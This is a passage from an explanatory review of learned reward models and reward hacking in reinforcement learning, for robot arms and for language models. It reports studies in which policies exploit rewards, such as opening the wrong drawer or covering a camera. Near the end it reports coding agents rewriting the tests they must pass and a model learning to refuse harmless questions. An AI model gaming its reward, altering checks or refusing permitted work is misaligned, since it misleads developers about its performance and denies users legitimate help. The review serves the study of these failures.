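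The new agents, trained with a finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their real score fell while their learned reward rose dramatically.

The original agents could have found the same loopholes. But once an agent exploits a loophole often enough for the behaviour to appear in the clips, new comparisons train the reward model to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. The original agents' success therefore depended on continuing corrections as well as on the reward model, and someone who reuses the model later doesn't get those continuing corrections.

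### Training a second policy on the same reward

McKinney and colleagues made this retraining test their main subject. Their first experiment used the half-cheetah, the simulated two-legged robot, which has to run forwards without using too much force. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the first policy trained between rounds. For each setting they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each.

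Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse, probably because it changed which clips were compared. When the first policy trained for 8 million steps in total, most of the comparisons were between clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged more evenly from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons of good runs has little data on the clumsy steps that a new policy starts with. A developer who judged these rewards by their first policies would have picked the worst ones for training new policies.

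The second experiment used a grid world called "stay inside". A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent earns its reward in the inside room. The first policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model learned little about the outside room and sometimes wrongly gave high rewards to cells in it. Some new policies did much better than the first one, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to zero.

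Averaging five reward models fixed this. In all 20 repetitions, the new policies did at least as well as the first ones. To see why averaging can help, suppose all five networks give the inside room a reward of 10, but each wrongly gives 20 to a different cell outside, which the other four give 0. A policy trained on any one network would go to the cell that network overrates. The average reward for each of these cells is only 4, so a policy trained on the average stays inside.

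A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons in these experiments, so human misunderstandings can't explain the failures. The tasks were simple, though, and the half-cheetah result may not hold everywhere. In a smaller grid world, longer training of the first policy did not harm the new ones. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all five networks share.

### Rewards that rely on incidental features

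Networks are likely to make the same mistake if the training data favour it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car that learns from human drivers. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the learned reward might favour braking when the light is on, whatever is happening on the road.

Researchers found a reward model that had learned the wrong rule in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square in one of two corners. They trained the model directly on the true reward, which is easier than learning from comparisons. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal, but the model learned to give 1 when no goal square is visible. Both rules give the same rewards in the training data because the agent covers the goal square when it reaches it.

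Michaud and colleagues measured which pixels affected the reward and then edited the pictures. When they removed the goal from the grid, the reward rose to nearly 1, although the agent had not reached anything. They then put goals in both corners at once and trained new policies.

| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere | 0 | About 0 |
| One goal, agent on it | 1 | About 1 |
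| Two goals, agent elsewhere | 0 | Slightly negative |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |

The learned reward was now wrong by about 1 whenever the agent succeeded. The new policies still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because standing on a goal still earned more than standing anywhere else. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would go straight to it. Large errors in reward values can therefore be harmless, but a rule that fits the training data perfectly can fail as soon as there is a new way to satisfy it.

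In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player scores. Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the score in their games to prevent this. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display after training the reward model, the reward became much noisier but not useless. A new agent trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the scores were 712 and 1,746, respectively.

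### Why a low average error is not enough

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after training. A small example shows how error can be low while regret is high.

Suppose a reward model should give 1 for every step with the middle drawer open and 0 otherwise. In a test on 10,000 camera images, it is exactly right on 9,999. In the remaining image, the gripper covers the camera and the model gives 2 instead of 0. Its average error is 2/10,000, or 0.0002, which looks excellent.

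A policy then trains on this learned reward, with 100 steps per attempt. An arm that opens the drawer in 20 steps and keeps it open collects 80. An arm that covers the camera after 5 steps and keeps it covered collects 190, although its true reward is 0.

The average error weights each situation by how often it occurs in the test data, but training changes how often it occurs. Here, training raises the frequency of the gripper covering the camera from one image in 10,000 to 95 steps out of 100. A larger test set doesn't solve this problem. If the gripper covered the camera in only one test image in a million, the average error would fall to 0.000002, but the best policy would still cover the camera.

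If the learned reward were never off by more than 0.01 in any state, the best policy under it could lose at most 0.02 of true reward per step. But no test can establish such a limit on the error for situations missing from the test data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the reward being optimised and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

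Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking for rewards that are reasonable stand-ins for the true one. A reward qualifies if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that some existing policy gets into. For example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when training on the stand-in produces a policy that gets less true reward than the existing policy did. They found this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model.

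Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for visiting situations that the existing one rarely visited. The measure they use, the χ² divergence, is 1 for a policy that spends all its time in situations that made up half of the existing policy's time, in the same proportions. For an arm that always covers the camera, when the existing policy did so one step in 10,000, it is about 10,000. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, gives the strength of the penalty as

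λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the spread of the learned reward and r is its correlation with the true one. A correlation of 0.9 requires a strength of 0.44σ, and a correlation of 0.99 only 0.14σ. The drawback is that the penalty can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare success. If the arm has almost never opened the drawer, learning to open it every time is also a large departure from what it did before.

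### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied a failure that is harder to notice than a covered camera, because the success rate rises while it happens.

In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further and fails to open the middle one, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer opening. The simulator records this from the drawer positions, which the reward models never receive. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

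| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8B) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The margins of error are about three to five points, so the 1.6-point increase in wrong-drawer openings could be chance, but the other increases could not. All five training runs with Robometer raised both the success rate and wrong-drawer openings. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from about 17% to 27% and concluded that the training had worked.

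The published recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, 73% of real successes passed this test, but so did 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the next table.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
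| Trained on the true success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The difference in success between the two trained policies could easily be due to chance. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer openings is probably real, although its margin of error is about ten points.

#### How the accuracy test missed it

Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850, where guessing would give 0.5. But when the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the AUROC was only 0.539.

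The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer openings made up 17% of all failures. In most of the other 83% the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored successes higher about 91% of the time:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The easy failures outnumber the difficult ones, so a model can do well on this measure even if it barely distinguishes one drawer from another. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflect whether the robot is opening a drawer, but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction.

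Liang and colleagues trained Robometer with mismatched instructions taken from other tasks, so Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

#### How training increases both outcomes

Many training methods raise a policy's score while penalising it for departing from the starting policy. With one common form of this penalty, the ideal policy can be calculated by multiplying the starting policy's probability of each attempt by exp(score/β), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

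Suppose attempts with the same outcome get the same score, and β is 0.5. The scores are invented, but the starting shares are close to the real ones.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 35% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.57 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 42% |

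Opening the correct drawer and opening a wrong one both become more common, although the correct opening scores higher. With weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the starting average, which is 0.37 in this example. In the real experiment, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 over all attempts.

The results of individual attempts fit this explanation. In a second set of runs, which began with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting positions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in some way other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 succeeded after training and 189 opened the wrong drawer.

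Stronger optimisation makes small differences between the top scores matter more. At β = 0.05, the invented scores lead to 90% successes and 10% wrong-drawer openings. But if the wrong drawer scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, the result would be 14% successes and 86% wrong-drawer openings. At β = 0.5, that same reward would raise success from 17% to 31%, so a short training run can look promising even though a longer one would end up worse than the starting policy.

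Luo and colleagues observed such a decline in a simpler setup, where the policy could only choose between 24 fixed noise sequences that lead to different movements. Across 26 such settings, including some with another task, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in success. The formula is less exact for ordinary training, which can also create movements the starting policy never made.

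#### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can use it before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Score them all with the learned reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

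Which attempts the wrong ones can replace depends on the task. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, so its reward is compared with the average for all attempts. Luo and colleagues also tested a task where the robot must put a red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the red cube less often. The reward for stacking the decoy is therefore compared only with the reward for successful attempts.

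Before training, they predicted whether stacks of the wrong cube would become more common in each of three arrangements of the cubes. In the first, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55, so they predicted an increase. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in the other two arrangements, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both, while success rose to 88% and 84%. One of these two arrangements was the same as the first except that the two cubes had swapped places.

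The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person could sort that many attempts by watching the videos. But the developer has to know which failures to look for, because someone who sorts attempts only into successes and failures won't find out that the robot is opening the wrong drawer.

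#### Removing the wrong drawer from the picture

Opening the wrong drawer earns a high score because the images show a drawer that has moved. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues' program therefore copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its original position, as if nothing had happened.

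With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9. Training on the true signal gave similar results. In the first cube arrangement, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, while policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores did so in 24.2%.

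Several simpler remedies failed. Stopping training earlier or optimising more gently only gave a smaller increase. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer still left wrong-drawer openings scoring higher than successes. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work in the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. In a real kitchen, nobody can close the upper drawer for the picture while leaving everything else as it was. The repair also covers only cases where the robot handles the wrong object. A robot that puts the right mug in the wrong place would still score too high, because the instruction names the mug.

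### Reducing false positives

Other researchers have tried to make the reward model itself mistake fewer failures for successes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) began by training a policy on a general vision-language model's judgements of whether a simulated robot had placed a nut on a peg. The learned reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

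Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction. It starts with a few demonstrations, usually three to ten, and cuts each one off at many different points. A person has marked when the task is complete, so every shorter clip comes with a correct answer. A second vision-language model receives examples of wrong answers and proposes a clearer instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

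share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

On a task where the robot moves a can, an instruction's score was the share of unfinished clips it rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepted. The original instruction accepted all the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, so it scored 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. The best new instruction accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, and scored 1.007. The small weight on finished clips prioritises avoiding false positives, but it also means that an instruction that rejects everything scores 1.000, almost as much as the best one. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

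Some of the new instructions were more precise, for example that the mug must be fully under the coffee machine. Others were odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, which apparently matched the colour the model detected when the gripper was holding it.

The drop from 26.1% to zero is weak evidence by itself, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the instruction. The trained policies are better evidence. In simulation, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones, and a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot did about as well with them as with a hand-written success test. But these policies also learned directly from the demonstrations, not only from the reward. Because every clip came from a successful demonstration, none showed a robot handling the wrong object.

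In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a new reward model instead. At each step, it writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video and then estimates progress. For its training data, they inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations, only some of which then recovered, and played sections of real videos backwards.

Policies trained from scratch with SOLE-R1 as the reward reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks that were not in SOLE-R1's training data, compared with seven tasks for GPT-5 as the reward and five for Gemini. SOLE-R1 did worse in RoboStep's comparison, averaging 11.8% on different tasks with a different training setup, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks and setup.

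When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, policies often reached high progress scores without solving the task. Policies that failed when trained on SOLE-R1 more often had low scores. SOLE-R1 usually identified the task as unfinished, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. This kind of failure is easier to manage because the owner can see from the low score that something is wrong.

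The failures added to SOLE-R1's training data seem to help limit reward hacking. A version trained only on expert videos, with simple reversals, led to substantially more reward hacking because it gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. The full version still makes some mistakes of this kind. It also misses brief events and misjudges objects partly out of view.

### How well test accuracy predicts training results

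Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data is an effective signal of how well it will work in training. They took one reward model at several stages of its training, along with the vision-language model it started from, and measured each version's mean error on simulated attempts it had not trained on. They then used each version to improve a pretrained policy on three tasks. Accuracy and the final success rate had a correlation of 0.83. Their real-robot results also support the conclusion, since RoboReward had a lower error than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and trained better policies.

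This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but the comparison was easy. An early version of a model is probably worse than a later one at almost everything, so almost any measure of quality would have correlated with success. Choosing between models with different training data is harder, because one can be more accurate on average and still be less accurate in the cases that a policy would exploit. In RoboStep's comparison, for example, policies trained from scratch with Robometer performed worst, although Robometer had ranked recorded attempts better than RoboReward and TOPReward.

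Lee and colleagues also measured only success. The policies in CriticHack would have looked fine by that standard, since their success rates rose. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest mean error of the 22 models in its own benchmark, yet training policies with it still raised wrong-drawer openings by 11.6 points. The two findings are compatible because a more accurate reward can increase successes without preventing a particular kind of failure from becoming more common.

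An accurate reward model can also train a policy too slowly. Accuracy here means ranking pairs correctly, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this ignores how far apart the scores are. A model that gives every failure 0.500 and every success 0.501 ranks all pairs correctly, but a policy gets almost no signal from such small differences. The paper proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, and that a less accurate one can do better.

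Luo and colleagues compared two predictors of how training would change wrong-drawer openings in the drawer task, using the simpler setup with fixed noise sequences. The first, how well Robometer separated successes from wrong-drawer openings before training, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later change. The second, how far the wrong-drawer openings scored above the average attempt, had a correlation of 0.80. Both predictors are calculated from the same few hundred attempts, so a developer who has already sorted and scored them can calculate the second without collecting or scoring any more.

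## Automatic checks and learned reward models in training language models

Reinforcement learning is also used to train language models, with the model as the agent. The state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of one, and a complete response is one attempt. The designer specifies the goal through a grader, which usually scores the completed response. As with the robot arm, the grader can be hand-written code or a model that learns from examples.

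### One task for each kind of reward

Suppose a language model is asked how many mugs are in a cabinet with three drawers of 14 mugs each. A few lines of code can find the final number in the response and give a reward of 1 if it is 42 and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For programming tasks, the grader runs unit tests, which feed inputs to the program and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For formal mathematics, the grader can be a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof checker needs no reference proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

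These rewards are sparse, and training copes by comparing several attempts at the same task. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model on 16 responses per question. The training algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If four of the 16 responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a task 2.5% of the time succeeds at least once in 33% of groups of 16, compared with 80% of groups of 64.

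Other requests have no reference answer for a program to match. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response sympathises and suggests a few steps for recovering. The other explains the role of the amygdala, a part of the brain, and tells the user to practise more. The first response is clearly better, but no short program could determine that.

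Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between two responses, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for pairs of robot clips. A newer option is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Developers can also give it a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used both

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on hand-written rewards alone. One reward checked the model's final answer to a maths problem or ran the model's program against test cases. Another, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

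DeepSeek says it did not use learned rewards on these tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit such rewards in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. These reasons are related, because a reward model that nobody updates is easier to exploit, as Ibarz and colleagues found with Atari games. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also recommends rules where developers want to scale up without retraining a reward model.

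But R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek fixed the mixing with another hand-written reward, the share of words in the right language, at a slight cost in performance. For general requests it trained two reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward would not simply favour longer ones.
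- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second stage of reinforcement learning, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described a similar division between rules and learned rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and tests for easily checked tasks. For harder tasks, the model being trained grades responses itself, guided by rubrics.

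### What a new domain costs

A new domain needs tasks, an environment and a grader for each task. For spreadsheet work, the environment might be a copy of Excel. A task might ask for a table of revenue by region, and its grader would compare the result with a reference solution. This example comes from an article for the research institute Epoch AI by Barber and Denain, who collected information from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build such environments.

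| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

The price of a website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A lab can buy a copy once and reuse it to train later models. Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as shared rights.

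The tasks can easily cost more than the environment. A website copy might cost $20,000 and support 300 tasks, which at $500 each would cost $150,000. Reusing the environment therefore saves only a small part of the cost of teaching a model to do something new on the same website. These sums are still small for a large lab. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

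*The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a much lower average price, about $4 per environment, for AutoEnv, which generates environments with coding agents. This price is hard to compare with the others because an environment can be anything from a small program to a faithful copy of a commercial product. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written website copies are too buggy to use.

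The computation used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should spend at least about $500 per task, and soon a few thousand, because a bad task wastes the computation spent on it. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound as long as higher prices buy better tasks. Smaller developers also pay for training. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists $100 per hour for training o4-mini, a 2025 model.

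Tasks also need the right difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a lab might discard the task and buy harder ones. A grader for spreadsheet tasks may therefore remain correct for years while its tasks become too easy to be useful.

### A learned check against a known answer

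Exact matching is unreliable for many questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data had a single number as the answer. In a collection covering many subjects, only 45.4% had answers that simple. For example, if the reference answer is that a wooden drawer sticks because "humidity makes the wood swell", a program that looks for that text would reject a correct response about "moisture expanding the timber".

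Su and colleagues kept the reference answers but replaced the matching rule with a learned verifier, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and judges whether the two answers agree. The reward is the probability the verifier assigns to "correct". Checking whether an answer agrees with a reference is much easier than judging it without one.

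The researchers trained the verifier, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 judgments by a model ten times as large. The judged responses came from a policy that was still learning, so they included the mistakes and messy formatting that a new policy would produce. The researchers then froze the verifier and used it to train new policies on 30,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects.

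| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 15.0% |
| Rule: the response contains the reference answer | 24.2% |
| The large model's judgment | 30.3% |
| The learned verifier | 31.2% |

The gap widened when Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 in a related experiment. Accuracy with the learned verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. DeepSeek had the opposite experience, as its learned reward failed under long training. The results probably differ because DeepSeek used rules for questions with short, definite answers, whereas Su and colleagues used a rule for answers that people can word in many ways.

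The verifier also worked on questions from new sources. Su and colleagues used it, unchanged, to train policies on two datasets that were not in its training data. These policies scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule. This is close to a retraining test on new data, although all the policies started from the language model that produced the verifier's training data.

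The large model used to train the verifier also graded the final results, so a policy that had learned to fool both would have looked accurate. But the large model's grades closely matched GPT-4o's on the same responses, so the results are probably not far off. A new subject also still needs questions with answers written by people who know it.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric lets a developer describe a good response without writing one rule that covers everything. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. The reward is

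reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose someone asks what to do about a burnt hand. An invented rubric with the paper's weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Suggests a loose covering | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | Yes |
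| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.69** |

Response B gives harmful advice but scores only slightly lower than a response that leaves something out. A developer could raise the weight on the pitfall, but would then have to tune weights again. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade from 1 to 10, although a weighted sum is easier to interpret.

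Researchers tested several ways of grading on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained policies on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
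| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Language models can apparently write rubrics about as well as people can if they have a good answer to work from. A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by 12. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it left out what each question required. An expert therefore still has to contribute to every prompt, but can supply an answer instead of a rubric.

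The test used physicians' rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that need no rubric. Training with rubrics gave up to 7% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training with an unguided grade. This shows that the benefit carries over to another format, but it doesn't test whether it carries over to another domain, because they chose the training questions to match the test's subjects.

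Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with definite answers worked better than using either alone.

The rubric and verifier experiments both trained models from the Qwen family. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, reports that even random or wrong rewards improve some Qwen models, so an improvement over the original policy is weak evidence that a reward is good. Comparisons between two rewards on the same model, as in the tables above, are more reliable.

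### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model can grade any request, including one without a reference answer or rubric, but it can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. In the presentation example, Lai and colleagues show a grader that prefers the sympathetic response because it contains a bulleted list. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on this grader could earn more reward by adding lists than by responding sympathetically.

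*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user among the features that learned rewards tend to favour. These features often accompany good responses in the training data, and they are easier to produce than good responses.

To address this, Lai and colleagues trained the grader on its explanations as well as its verdicts. They rewarded it only if it picked the better response and a second model judged that its explanation agreed with a reference explanation. They then used several graders to train the same policy on prompts from a chat website.

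| Grader | Chat (WildBench) | Maths (AIME 2025) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 72.8 | 67.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 83.7 | 64.1 | 59.1 |
| The same model, trained on verdicts | 88.1 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| The same model, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.6 | 67.2 | 61.7 |

Training the grader on verdicts alone hardly improved the average, and for a smaller grader it made the average slightly worse. Training on reasons as well raised the average at both sizes. The rewards improved the policy's chat responses. No version of the grader improved the policy's mathematics, which the training prompts mostly didn't cover, and at best the rewards did little damage to it.

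The reference explanations are an extra cost. Few datasets include them, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of them.

### How well benchmarks predict training results

Training a policy on every available reward model is expensive, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one good response above three others. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

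The benchmark score predicts very well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses.

The benchmark's predictions for reinforcement learning were much worse. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify the bad ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies that were about equally good. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. The researchers therefore recommend applying a good reward model's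 training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. How well a learned reward works for text can thus depend on the learner, much as it can for robots.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used to train language models.

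More recent evidence is mixed. Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models with almost equal scores on a version of RewardBench 2, 88.5 for RRM-32B and 87.9 for Qwen3-14B. Reward rose during training with both models, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

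Across all the graders the researchers used to train policies, accuracy on this benchmark correlated at 0.38 with the policies' average performance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a verdict counted only if its reasons were also sound. This stricter measure is promising, but the comparison included only a handful of graders, and the researchers had trained some of them to do well on that measure.

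Two papers from April 2026 also found limited predictive power. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking mistakes are harmless in training and can even help. It proposes measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predict training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalisation benchmarks.

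The most recent result is more favourable. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026) trained a search agent with a small reward model. An independent judge graded the agent's attempts on a seven-grade scale, and the share in the top three grades rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Training with a reward model that scored lower on the benchmark also improved the agent, but the final share was about ten percentage points lower. The benchmark therefore ranked the two reward models correctly, although a random ranking would have had an even chance of doing the same.

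A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models. To choose between good ones, it is safer to run a short training experiment with each and have an independent grader judge the results.

### Automatic checks that check too little

A hand-written check does not give an answer a higher score for using bulleted lists, but a policy can exploit anything the check leaves out. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues also describe coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

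To measure this problem, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used easily computed automatic rewards to train models that answered questions about images. In one experiment with charts, the reward checked only the format of the response. The reward rose to 4.7 times its original value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its original value.

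In the main experiment, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues compared three rewards:

- The first checked only the structure of the response and favoured refusals. The smallest model learned to refuse harmless questions, and a much larger judge model classed 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking.
- The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, which lowered the rate to 25.5%.
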